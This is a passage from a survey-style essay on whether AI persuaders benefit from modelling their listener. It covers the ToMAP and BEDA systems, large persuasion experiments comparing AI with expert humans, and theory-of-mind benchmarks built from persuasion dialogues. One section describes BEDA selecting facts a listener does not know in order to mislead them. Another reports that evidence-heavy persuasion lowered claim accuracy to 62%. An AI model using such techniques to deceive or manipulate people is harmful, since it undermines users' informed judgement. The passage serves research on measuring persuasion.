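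The objections and scores go into the persuader's prompt, with an instruction not to accept any of them. A sensible persuader might attack the deciding vote, since the listener seems undecided about it. This is an explicit listener model like the one in the university fees system, but nobody had to write the objections by hand.

To measure persuasion, the researchers ask the listener to rate its agreement with the claim and, separately, with the opposite claim, because language models sometimes agree with both. Each rating runs from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree). If $a$ is the rating for the claim and $c$ the rating for its opposite, the agreement score is

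$$S = 0.5 + \frac{a - c}{8}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. The persuader's reward for a turn depends on the score before its argument and the score after the listener's reply:

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{1 - S_{\text{before}}} & \text{if agreement rises or stays the same} \\[2ex] \dfrac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{before}}} & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

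Suppose the listener partly disagrees with the claim (1) and partly agrees with its opposite (3), which gives a score of 0.25. After one argument it is neutral about both, and the score rises to 0.5. The persuader has gained 0.25 of a possible 0.75, so the reward is 0.33. Another rise of 0.25 would earn a reward of 0.5, because it is half of the remaining 0.5. Han and colleagues designed the reward this way because they expect further agreement to be harder to win from a listener who already mostly agrees.

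The formula also penalises mistakes heavily when the listener is hostile. Starting from 0.25, a rise of 0.125 adds 0.17 to the reward, but a fall of the same size subtracts 0.5. Smaller terms in the reward penalise arguments that are too long or repeat earlier ones.

ToMAP treats each turn as a separate task because reinforcement learning was difficult to apply to whole conversations. It rewards only the change in the listener that immediately follows a turn, so a question earns no reward for making a later argument more effective. Training therefore does little to encourage persuasive questions.

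### Training gains and listener-model gains

The researchers trained two small persuaders, each with three billion parameters, using Qwen2.5-7B as the listener. They then tested both on Qwen2.5-7B and on two listeners that were not used in training. The table gives the average rise in the agreement score over a conversation, in percentage points.

| Persuader | Listener | Untrained | Reinforcement learning alone | With listener modules |
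|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.44 | 14.70 | 19.19 |
| Qwen2.5 | LLaMa3.1 | 5.38 | 12.88 | 11.25 |
| Qwen2.5 | Phi-4 | 21.47 | 16.21 | 21.99 |
| **Qwen2.5** | **Average** | **11.76** | **14.60** | **17.48** |
| LLaMa3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.07 | 19.03 | 23.83 |
| LLaMa3.2 | LLaMa3.1 | 7.85 | 17.66 | 18.86 |
| LLaMa3.2 | Phi-4 | 19.19 | 28.61 | 30.35 |
| **LLaMa3.2** | **Average** | **12.37** | **21.76** | **24.35** |

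ToMAP's headline result is that its Qwen persuader scored 17.48, 39.4% higher than the 12.54 of GPT-4o, a much larger model. But GPT-4o had neither the listener information nor any training for this task, so the comparison combines the effects of both. With reinforcement learning but no listener modules, the Qwen persuader beats GPT-4o by 16% and the LLaMa persuader beats it by 74%, a larger margin than the Qwen persuader achieves with the modules.

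Reinforcement learning added 2.84 points for the Qwen persuader and 9.39 for the LLaMa persuader. The listener modules added another 2.88 and 2.59 points, which is half of the total gain for Qwen and about a fifth for LLaMa. The paper's text gives the modules' relative gain over reinforcement learning as 26%, but its reported averages imply 20% for Qwen and 12% for LLaMa.

The averages also hide big differences between listeners. Against LLaMa3.1, the Qwen persuader did worse with the modules than with reinforcement learning alone on all three collections of topics (10.77 against 12.15, 12.10 against 13.59, and 10.89 against 12.89). Against Phi-4, it did much better with the modules, mainly because reinforcement learning alone had made it worse. With the modules, it performed about as well as it had before any training. This gain against Phi-4 accounts for roughly two-thirds of the Qwen persuader's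 average gain from the modules.

Han and colleagues report that the modules improved on reinforcement learning alone in 13 of 18 tests. The modules improved results in all six tests with the listener used in training. With unfamiliar listeners, they improved results in seven tests and worsened them in five.

The researchers also tried the Qwen persuader on two larger listeners. Against Qwen3-Next-80B, the modules raised the average shift from 7.67 to 12.08. Against GPT-4o mini, the average barely changed, from 10.87 to 10.79. Across all these tests, the modules added between 4.4 and 4.8 points when the listener was a Qwen model, while the change with other listeners ranged from −1.6 to 5.8 points.

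A plausible explanation is that the network learned how Qwen models in particular respond to arguments. Checking this would require measuring its accuracy separately for each listener, but the published accuracy figures are only for Qwen2.5-7B.

The paper includes dialogues between the persuader and each of the three original listeners on one topic. The persuader argues that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment and hurt small businesses. Qwen2.5-7B finally concedes that an abrupt increase could have undesired results, and its score rises by 0.375. Phi-4's score doesn't change. LLaMa3.1 cites Federal Reserve research against the claim and moves 0.25 further from it.

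### What the attitude predictor adds

The persuader gets a list of likely objections and a guess at how strongly this listener holds each one. Only the guess tracks the listener's state. Han and colleagues trained further versions of the Qwen persuader to separate the effects of the list and the guess, and tested these versions against Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.44 |
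| Trained with the objections only | 11.86 |
| Trained with no listener information | 14.70 |
| Trained with objections and predicted attitudes | 19.19 |
| Trained with objections and the listener's true attitudes | 19.42 |
| Trained with objections and predicted attitudes, tested without either | 14.47 |

Adding predicted attitudes to the objections raises the shift by 7.3 points, which the researchers take as evidence that the predictor is crucial. However, the version with only the objections did 2.8 points worse than the one with no listener information, so part of the 7.3 points makes up for that loss. The two modules together add 4.5 points over reinforcement learning alone.

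The last row comes close to isolating the effect of the objections and attitudes, because it removes them and keeps the persuader the same. Without them, the persuader's average falls by 4.7 points, to almost exactly the level of the persuader that never had them. It hadn't become better at arguing in general, so the gain depends on having the information during the conversation. This is the paper's best evidence for the listener modules, at least with the listener they were built for.

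Oddly, though, the listener's true attitudes were hardly more useful than the predicted ones. Han and colleagues conclude that the predictor is reliable. On a test set with the five ratings equally represented, it chose correctly 59.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for GPT-4o and 20% for random guessing. But its mean squared error was 1.62, which implies that its wrong answers typically missed by two points, the distance from "agree" to "neutral". A program that always predicted "neutral" would have an error of 2.0, better than GPT-4o's 2.27 and not much worse than the predictor's.

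In the first section's invented example, a classifier with 70% accuracy gave less than half the benefit of perfect knowledge. Here, a predictor with 60% accuracy apparently gives nearly all of it. A persuader may need only a rough idea of what the listener thinks. The result could also be luck, because each version was trained separately and Han and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs.

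The scores may also help for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. During training, the persuader that had them began to write longer private notes before each argument, and this extra planning might help even if the scores were wrong. Training a persuader on scores from somebody else's conversation would test this. If it did as well as ToMAP, the benefit couldn't come from information about the listener.

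The modules made a bigger difference in longer conversations. In a test extended from three turns to ten, the persuader trained with reinforcement learning alone stopped improving and then got worse. By the tenth turn it was about one point ahead of the untrained model, while ToMAP was 10.6 points ahead. The persuader without modules also repeated itself more as training went on. A fresh list of objections would give a persuader something new to talk about even if the attitude scores were useless, and this probably matters more by the eighth turn than by the second.

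Han and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the persuaders' strategies. ToMAP made more concessions than the untrained model, appealed more to common ground and more often answered objections before the listener raised them. The comparison leaves out the version trained with reinforcement learning but without the listener modules, so the training alone might explain these differences.

Giving the same information to untrained models had little effect. It raised GPT-4o's average against Qwen2.5-7B from 10.17 to 11.69, but asking GPT-4o to think for longer raised it to 12.10. DeepSeek-R1 and the untrained Qwen persuader did slightly worse with the information. Putting a list of objections and scores in a language model's prompt is evidently not enough for the model to use them well.

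### BEDA's limits on what the persuader can say

ToMAP deals with that problem by training the persuader to use the information. *BEDA* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses estimated beliefs to restrict what it can talk about.

BEDA starts with a list of facts that might come up. For each fact, one trained classifier estimates the probability that it is true, and another estimates the probability that the listener knows it. The system then keeps only the facts that suit its purpose. To cooperate, it chooses facts that are very likely true and that the listener very likely knows. To mislead or outmanoeuvre the listener, it needs facts that the listener probably doesn't know:

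$$P(\text{fact is true}) \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{listener does not know it}) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

If $\epsilon$ were 0.1, the system would have to be at least 90% sure of both. The language model then writes a message based on the facts that pass.

In one test of BEDA, language models play a homeowner and a burglar, and the homeowner tries to trick the burglar into opening the wrong container. A Rolex is in a resin container that is making a noise. BEDA correctly estimates that the burglar doesn't know about the noise, so the homeowner mentions it to make the resin container seem suspicious, and the burglar chooses the other one.

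Li and colleagues ran this game with seven models playing the homeowner. They included the kind of control that ToMAP lacks, in which BEDA chooses facts using random beliefs. On average, the homeowner succeeded 56.9% of the time without belief estimates, 58.8% with random ones and 68.3% with BEDA's. Most of the gain therefore came from getting the burglar's beliefs right, not from having a list of facts.

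Random beliefs lowered success more in a cooperative game, where two players compare lists of friends to find the one they share. They cut GPT-4o mini's success rate from 68.8% to 33.3%, so comparing BEDA with random beliefs would exaggerate BEDA's value in this game. Compared with using no belief estimates, BEDA raised the success rate by an average of 9.3 percentage points across five models. Most of that gain came from GPT-3.5, which rose from 10.7% to 41.1%. The other four gained an average of 4 points, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, did slightly worse with BEDA.

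Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step alone raised the figure to 32.6%, without any estimate of what the other player believed. As with GPT-4o in the ToMAP tests, a change that makes a model reason more can provide much of the benefit of a listener model.

With GPT-4, BEDA also succeeded more often in this game (82.5%) than MindDial (76.0%), an earlier system that puts all its belief estimates in the prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that a system needs both belief estimates and a good way of using them. This agrees with ToMAP's results for untrained models, although BEDA and MindDial may also differ in how accurately they estimate beliefs.

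These games are easier to model than an argument about politics. The burglar either has or hasn't heard about the noise, and BEDA's classifiers were correct about 90% of the time in both games. Their accuracy fell to 74% in a negotiation over camping supplies, where they had to predict what the other side wanted. Someone also has to give BEDA the list of facts in advance, which would be difficult for most subjects people argue about.

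### Belief change as a training reward

A system can also use the listener's beliefs in training without ever showing them to the persuader. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, with simulated listeners in situations such as healthcare and financial advice. After each reply, they copy the conversation and ask the listener three yes-or-no questions in the copy, such as whether it is more open to the proposal than before. The change in how strongly the listener leans towards "yes" becomes part of the persuader's reward.

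The persuader sees only the conversation, so it adapts to the listener implicitly. It won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the same model trained with a reward that covered only the final decision and another model's rating of its strategy. When the researchers doubled the weight on belief change, the persuader moved the listener's beliefs just as far, but agreement fell to 30%.

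Unlike ToMAP, this persuader gets credit for changes in belief that come several turns after a message, so it can benefit from asking questions first. About 80% of its opening messages contained a question about the listener's concerns or constraints. By the middle of the conversation, it had mostly moved on to concrete plans and requests for a decision. Before training, the model already asked fewer questions as conversations went on, so training may have strengthened an existing tendency.

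Liu and colleagues also tested the persuader on language models not used in its training. It won full agreement from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of conversations and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%, more than any of the untrained persuaders they tried. They didn't test the version trained without the belief reward on these models, so the benefit of rewarding belief change might, like ToMAP's, depend on the listener.

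## The case that a listener model adds little

The third view of listener modelling is that listeners mostly don't differ in ways that call for different arguments, contrary to the assumption behind ToMAP and the other trained persuaders. People start from very different opinions, but on this view a good argument moves nearly all of them in the same direction and by a similar amount. A persuader should therefore find the best argument and use it on everyone.

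A simple model shows how little this would leave for a profile to do. Suppose message $m$ moves listener $i$ by

$$\tau_i(m) = \alpha_m + \beta_i + \gamma_{im}$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is the average strength of the message, $\beta_i$ is how easily this listener is moved by anything, and $\gamma_{im}$ is how well the message suits this listener in particular, which averages zero across listeners. A persuader with no information uses the message with the highest $\alpha$. One who knows everything picks the best message for each listener, and on average gains

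$$G = \mathbb{E}_i\Bigl[\max_m\,(\alpha_m + \gamma_{im})\Bigr] - \max_m \alpha_m$$

The term $\beta_i$ drops out because it is the same for every message the persuader could pick. If $\gamma$ is zero for everyone, the gain is also zero.

Suppose two arguments are equally strong on average, and the effect of each varies independently across listeners, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point on a 100-point opinion scale. Perfect knowledge of every listener would then add 0.56 points. If one argument is two points stronger on average, perfect knowledge would add only 0.05, because the stronger argument is nearly always the right choice. But with ten equally strong arguments the gain would rise to about 1.5 points, and a language model can write as many arguments as needed.

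### Similar responses to the same message

The political scientist Alexander Coppock calls this pattern "persuasion in parallel", also the title of his 2023 book. In 2020 he, Hill and Vavreck published the results of 59 randomised experiments on political advertising under a title that states the finding, *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, likewise describes the effects of political advertisements as consistently "small and uniform".

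Advertisements are a rather weak test of the idea, though. If an advertisement hardly moves anyone, it can't move one group much more than another. Conversations with language models have much larger effects, so people's responses to them can differ more. Similar averages across groups can also hide differences within them. Men and women might respond identically on average to an argument about cost, while people with and without savings respond very differently.

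In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) directly measured the gain from tailoring. Their experiment, described in the first section, compared advertisements picked to suit the viewer with the single advertisement that had done best with everyone. Tailoring helped, but according to MIT Sloan, choosing advertisements by several attributes, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than choosing them by one.

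MIT News announced that microtargeting works, but it also quoted David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying that they "didn't find much evidence" that it does. The two statements are compatible because Rand was talking about detailed profiles. A campaign that knows one relevant fact about each voter may already have most of the available gain, so a system that estimates 81 psychological and demographic measures may add little.

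Testing advertisements is also a realistic alternative to profiling people. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 American elections, in which 51 campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Campaigns that do this can look for the highest $\alpha$ without knowing anything about the person who will see the advertisement.

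### Messages written for one reader

Tappin and colleagues could only choose among existing advertisements. A language model can write a new message for each reader, which ought to fit that reader better. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this in the GPT-4 experiment described in the first section. According to Noels and colleagues' summary, the messages were broadly persuasive, but the tailored ones were no more reliably effective than good generic ones.

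The null result is somewhat more convincing because the researchers told GPT-4 it was a microtargeting specialist only when they asked for tailored messages. If that had any effect, it probably improved those messages, yet they still had no clear advantage.

In a related experiment, GPT-4 imitated the language and beliefs of a political party, so that a reader could get a message that seemed to come from their own side. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports that GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as those of human experts, and more so on some issues. In a sample of 4,955 people, there was no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between the role-played messages and ones GPT-4 wrote without the role-play.

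### Personalisation compared with other improvements

The largest test of personalisation in conversation is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with a position, talked to a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

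The researchers tried three ways of using information about the listener. The simplest added the person's opinion, and their own explanation of it, to the model's prompt. In the second, they trained models further on successful conversations, about half of which came with a profile. Each profile contained the opinion, the explanation and nine other facts, including the person's age, party, political knowledge and how important they considered the issue.

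The third method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one, with or without the listener's profile.

Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Without it, the models moved people by 8.5 points, so personalisation increased the effect by about 5%. No method in any of the experiments added more than one point. With this many participants, the experiments could show that personalisation has a small effect, which is much more informative than an ordinary null result.

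The table compares it with other changes that the researchers tested.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods | 0.43 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
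| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

On average, personalisation matters less than model size, further training and prompting, as the researchers conclude, but the ranking is less clear for somebody using a commercial model. The reward model's gain of 0.63 points there is hard to distinguish from personalisation's 0.43, and larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive than smaller ones. Only two changes, choosing a good model and telling it to use evidence, clearly increase persuasion more than a listener profile does. A short survey also takes far fewer resources than ten times the computation.

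Two of the instructions in the experiment asked the model to pay attention to the listener. One was based on deep canvassing, in which a canvasser draws out a person's views before making any argument. The other, moral reframing, ties the argument to the listener's core values. Both did significantly worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. A model that uses the first few of seven turns to ask questions has fewer left for arguing, so the listener's answers may still have helped, but the result suggests they helped less than the arguments they displaced.

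The instruction to use evidence greatly increased the number of factual claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. At that rate, everything the models learned about their listeners added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims.

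This comparison is rough, because the instructions changed more than the number of claims. With the evidence instruction, only 62% of that model's claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise.

### Language models against expert persuaders

If a listener model adds little, a persuader that relies mainly on facts should be able to beat people who are good at reading their listeners. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several groups of human persuaders in text conversations about ten British policy questions. The human groups included winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 past conversations. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

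The researchers prompted every model in these comparisons to persuade by providing information. They mention no listener profile in their description of the method. Apart from its instructions, each model had what the listener typed, which the human persuaders could also see.

| Human persuaders | Average change in listeners, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
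| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

As coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and could look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive.

The length and speed of the AI's replies help to explain its lead. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). If the lead had come from better listener modelling, part of it would probably have survived, since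 the AI still had access to everything its listeners wrote.

But shorter replies leave less room to answer what a listener has said. Under the length limit, listeners' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they learned each fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by about 7. So the limit mostly removed information, but it probably removed some adaptation too.

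The researchers also divided listeners in 14 ways to check whether the AI's lead depended on the listener. The AI was significantly ahead in 46 of the 49 resulting groups. Only two characteristics clearly changed the size of its lead. The lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable, and it was somewhat larger for people who knew less about the issue. These are quantitative interactions, like the one with tamoxifen. A campaign might use them to decide where its AI would help most, but they give no reason to send any of these groups a human persuader instead.

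In a final experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the charity in the PersuasionForGood dialogues. The fundraisers' firm had previously raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.4 pence and the AI by 17.2 pence. The researchers had told the AI to use the same strategy with everybody, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

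People gave real money, so this is far better evidence about fundraising than KDDI's predicted donations. It shows that a persuader can do very well without a profile. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a version of the AI with a profile, so nobody knows whether one would have raised more. The best general strategy may also depend on the aim. They cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations, which are good at changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

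### What a small average leaves open

Supporters of listener modelling can reply that these experiments used the wrong facts. Knowing somebody's reasons may be valuable even if knowing their age and party is useless. This is a good answer to Tappin and colleagues, who targeted voters by general characteristics. It is weaker against *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where the simplest method gave the model each person's opinion and their reasons for it in their own words. That method still added less than a point, even though it supplied almost the same information that Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo before it argued against conspiracy theories.

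The models may have made poor use of the listener information they had. ToMAP's results suggest that putting this information in a prompt does little unless the model is trained to use it. The other two methods did include such training, but neither was an ideal test. Further training on successful conversations did not make models significantly more persuasive even in general. The reward model could only choose among 12 candidate replies, and if they all made much the same argument, a profile couldn't help it find a better one.

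An average can also hide large effects on a few people. If a profile added 8.6 points for one listener in 20 and nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.43 points. This could easily happen if a good general argument already answers most people's reasons and only the occasional listener has an unusual one. Jones and Bergen note that Costello and colleagues partly credit their success to the model's familiarity with little-known versions of conspiracy theories. A campaign on a popular issue could probably ignore such listeners, but a doctor trying to persuade one patient would have to consider that the patient might be one of them.

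A gain of 0.43 points on an opinion scale is not the same as 0.43% of votes, but if it were, a campaign that reached a million people would win over another 4,300, which could decide a close election. The campaign would gain about five times as much by telling its model to use evidence, but it could do both. Even a small gain may be worth having for a persuader who already holds the data.

### Useless or redundant

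A profile that adds nothing may be useless, or it may only repeat what the persuader learns from the conversation. In the first section's two-type example, a persuader who could already identify the listener's type with 70% accuracy would gain 4.5 points from a perfect profile instead of 7.5.

In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, readers got a single message and couldn't reply, so GPT-4 could learn about them only from the details they had supplied. Redundancy therefore can't explain the result. Those details were of little use for writing that kind of message, at least to that model with that prompt.

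In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the listener profile may well have been redundant. Participants had just written down their reasons for the survey, and it would be natural to repeat them when a chatbot disagreed. A model without the profile would then learn them only a turn or two later. Conversation was more persuasive than a fixed message, by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 with GPT-4.5. Some of that advantage may have come from adapting to the listener, but it may equally have come from having seven turns to present facts instead of 200 words.

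An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the profile to half of the persuaders and, independently, preventing half of them from adapting to replies. The profile would be redundant in ordinary conversation if it helped only the persuaders that couldn't adapt, and useless if it helped neither group.

Whether a profile is redundant or useless matters outside paid surveys, where few people will spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. A profile that only repeats what the listener would reveal in conversation becomes valuable when the listener says little or leaves early. The existing experiments don't quite cover this case. Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages but did not tailor them to the reader's own stated reasons. The 0.43-point estimate includes tailoring to those reasons, but it comes entirely from conversations.

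## Theory-of-mind tests built from persuasion and negotiation

A listener profile is redundant only if the persuader can learn the same things from the conversation. Several research groups have tested how well language models do this, mostly by showing them a conversation and asking what each speaker wants, believes or intends.

The best-known test of theory of mind is much simpler. In a short story, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. People with theory of mind predict that Sally will look in the basket, because she believes the marble is still there. Language models often pass written versions of this test, but small changes to the story can make them fail. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, also point out that anyone can pass without thinking about Sally's beliefs, by using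 the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them.

The story also leaves out much of what makes a real listener hard to understand. In negotiation or persuasion, the two sides want different things, reveal their views gradually and may have reasons to withhold some of them.

### Labels for belief, desire and intention

*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) builds a test from CaSiNo, a collection of conversations in which two people play campsite neighbours dividing packages of food, water and firewood. Each player starts with an assigned ranking of the three items, which the other player doesn't know.

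The labels follow the belief-desire-intention model, which goes back to a 1987 book by the philosopher Michael Bratman. In NegotiationToM, a player's desire is their ranking of the items, as far as the conversation has revealed it. Their belief is what they think the other player's ranking is. Their intention is the purpose of a message, such as describing a need or finding out what the other player wants.

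In one labelled conversation, the first player would rather have food than firewood, because there is a forest nearby. The second player also needs food, doesn't care much for water, and asks for all three packages of firewood, two of food and one of water. The annotators ranked the second player's desires as food, firewood, water, and gave the same ranking for what the first player believes those desires to be. After the first player rejects the offer, the second asks for all the firewood again but only one package of food, and the annotators changed both rankings to firewood, food, water.

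Only the evidence about the second player's assigned ranking changed, not the ranking itself, so the conversation tests revising a belief as information comes in rather than following a change of mind. In every round, each player's belief matches the other's desire, so a model could answer both questions by summarising what the players have said. A summary wouldn't be enough for the marble story, because Sally's belief differs from the facts.

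The annotators mostly agreed on desires and beliefs, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.72 and 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The intention labels come from CaSiNo's existing labels for negotiating strategies, and at least one looks wrong. In the last message of the example, the second player argues that the first won't need firewood because they are close to the forest. The list of intentions includes undermining the other side's needs, but the label for this message is "no intention".

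Chan and colleagues report that language models did significantly worse than people on the test, even when they reasoned step by step.

### Static and changing states

A persuader's aim usually stays the same, while the listener may start to agree. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to compare how well models infer static and changing mental states. Its 525 conversations, on 35 subjects, come from DailyPersuasion, a dataset written by GPT-4.

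In one conversation, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, but Alice wants to go shopping. At each turn, models answer multiple-choice questions about whether Bob and Alice are each likely to join the tour (desire), what each thinks the other's attitude to it is (belief), and what each is trying to do (intention). Two more questions cover which strategy Bob will use next and whether a given strategy is effective.

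The human scores come from a majority vote of three computer science students. Most of the percentages are consistent with about 91 questions of each type, from fewer than 20 conversations, so these scores are rough.

| Question | Chance | Students | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader's desire | 50.0% | 100% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Listener's desire | 33.3% | 84.6% | 50.1% | 68.7% |
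| Persuader's belief | 25.0% | 92.3% | 89.5% | 83.6% |
| Listener's belief | 25.0% | 87.9% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| Persuader's intention | 16.7% | 78.0% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| Listener's intention | 25.0% | 94.5% | 88.8% | 87.5% |
| Next strategy | 25.0% | 86.8% | 73.0% | 77.1% |
| Whether a strategy is effective | 50.0% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 95.9% |

GPT-4o almost always identified what the persuader wanted but was right about the listener's desire only half the time. The first question has two possible answers and the second has three, so guessing is right more often on the first. After correcting for chance, GPT-4o got 98% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on the persuader's desire and 25% on the listener's, while the students got 100% and 77%. The listener's desire, which changes during the conversation, was therefore harder for people to judge too, but by much less. The models were least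 accurate about it in the middle of a conversation, when the listener was wavering.

Some of GPT-4o's difficulty may come from the labels. The seven other models in the test, most of them much smaller, all did better on the listener's desire, scoring between 61% and 71%. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled most of these answers, guided by 25 conversations that students had labelled. GPT-4o may have distinguished "neutral" from "not likely" differently.

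DeepSeek-V3 also labelled the persuaders' intentions, choosing from six principles of persuasion such as authority and scarcity. In one example, Bob recommends Bali for its rafting, volcanoes and hidden waterfalls. GPT-4o answered that he is offering benefits, but the label was that he wants Bali to seem unique or scarce. Yu and colleagues suspect that training for politeness and safety biases models towards answers like GPT-4o's. They may be right, but GPT-4o's answer seems at least as good as the label.

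GPT-4o answered every question about the listener's desire correctly in 19% of conversations, compared with 61% for the students. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions but lowered its share of fully correct conversations to 7%, so its mistakes must have been spread over more conversations.

### Inferring a state and choosing a strategy

A persuader who knows what the listener wants still has to choose a strategy. If Bob wants Alice to go on a tour but she wants to go shopping, he could try to make the tour sound better or suggest doing both. In PersuasiveToM, the seven models other than GPT-4o identified the listener's intention in 82% to 88% of cases but the persuader's next strategy in only 59% to 66%. Reasoning step by step helped most models choose a strategy but didn't consistently help them infer beliefs and desires.

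However, the "correct" strategy is only the one GPT-4 used next when it wrote the conversation. Alice mentions shopping in her first reply. Bob then stresses how rare the flowers are and talks about the garden's history before he suggests going shopping afterwards. A good persuader might have suggested this immediately, but a model that chose it at that point would be marked wrong. That strategy could easily be among the options, because the wrong answers are strategies from other turns of the same conversation.

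The question about effectiveness has a different problem. Every strategy in this conversation is labelled "effective", including the talk about the garden's history, after which the label for Alice's desire falls from "neutral" to "not likely". If the other conversations are similar, a model could get a near-perfect score by labelling every strategy "effective".

### Conversations in which the persuader knows too much

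Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Persuasion Should be Double-Blind*, make a more basic criticism of DailyPersuasion, which lets the persuader see the listener's thoughts and the listener see the persuader's strategy. They argue that both should be hidden, much as neither patients nor doctors in a double-blind drug trial know who is getting the drug.

In one odd conversation, the listener wants to invest in a shopping mall and the persuader recommends housing. The listener never argues for the mall, but brings up city growth, one of the persuader's own arguments for housing. The listener also asks about "investment in the long run" just before the persuader uses a strategy called "long-term investment". Because PersuasiveToM uses conversations from the same collection, a model could sometimes find the next strategy by matching words, without working out what the listener thinks.

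To avoid this, Zhang and Zhou built CToMPersu, a collection of 6,275 conversations in which separate language models play the two sides. GPT-4o first writes the listener's beliefs and desires. Only the listener sees them, so the persuader has to infer them from the conversation.

In CToMPersu, the persuader follows a theory of how people change each other's behaviour. To stop someone going to the post office, you can convince them it's closed or remove their need to post a letter. To get them to go, you need them both to believe it's open and to have a letter to post. The persuader therefore addresses the listener's belief in one round and their desire in the next.

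This fixes the worst problem, but the listeners are still unusually easy to read. They are instructed when to reveal a belief and when to reveal a desire, and the researchers assume the listeners will state their concerns openly. A third model, the observer, also corrects the persuader's wrong guesses. In one case, the persuader keeps talking about the listener's budget, and the observer points out that the listener wants to relax. Such corrections make the conversations more coherent, but they also hide mistakes a real persuader would make.

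Zhang and Zhou checked the data by asking GPT-3.5 whether each listener had been persuaded. They then ran a stricter test, in which GPT-3.5 had to identify the listener's beliefs and desires and decide whether the persuader had addressed them.

| Collection | Who wrote it | Persuaded, simple test | Persuaded, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersuasionForGood | People | 88.9% | 79.9% |
| DailyPersuasion | GPT-4 | 90.8% | 54.8% |
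| CToMPersu | Separate language models | 90.8% | 82.0% |

They conclude that CToMPersu is closer to human conversation. DailyPersuasion's large drop suggests that something is wrong with it, but CToMPersu's high score is less impressive because its persuaders followed the same theory as the stricter test. GPT-3.5 is also a poor judge of persuasion. It counted 80% to 89% of PersuasionForGood listeners as persuaded, but only 54% of listeners in that collection gave any money.

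### A small model that beat GPT-5

*Think Thrice Before You Speak* reports that the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B can infer listeners' desires and beliefs and predict strategies better than GPT-5. The researchers relabelled 504 conversations from PersuasiveToM. In the new labels, a desire is unwilling, hesitant or willing, a belief is a short statement such as a doubt about the benefits, and a strategy is one of nine types.

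The researchers didn't retrain Qwen3-8B. They kept 100 conversations for the test and used the other 404 as a library of 1,564 labelled examples. To infer a listener's desire, the system summarises the latest exchange, finds the five most similar examples, and combines their labels with the model's own estimate:

$$d^* = \arg\max_{d}\;\bigl[\alpha\, P_{\text{model}}(d) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{examples}}(d)\bigr]$$

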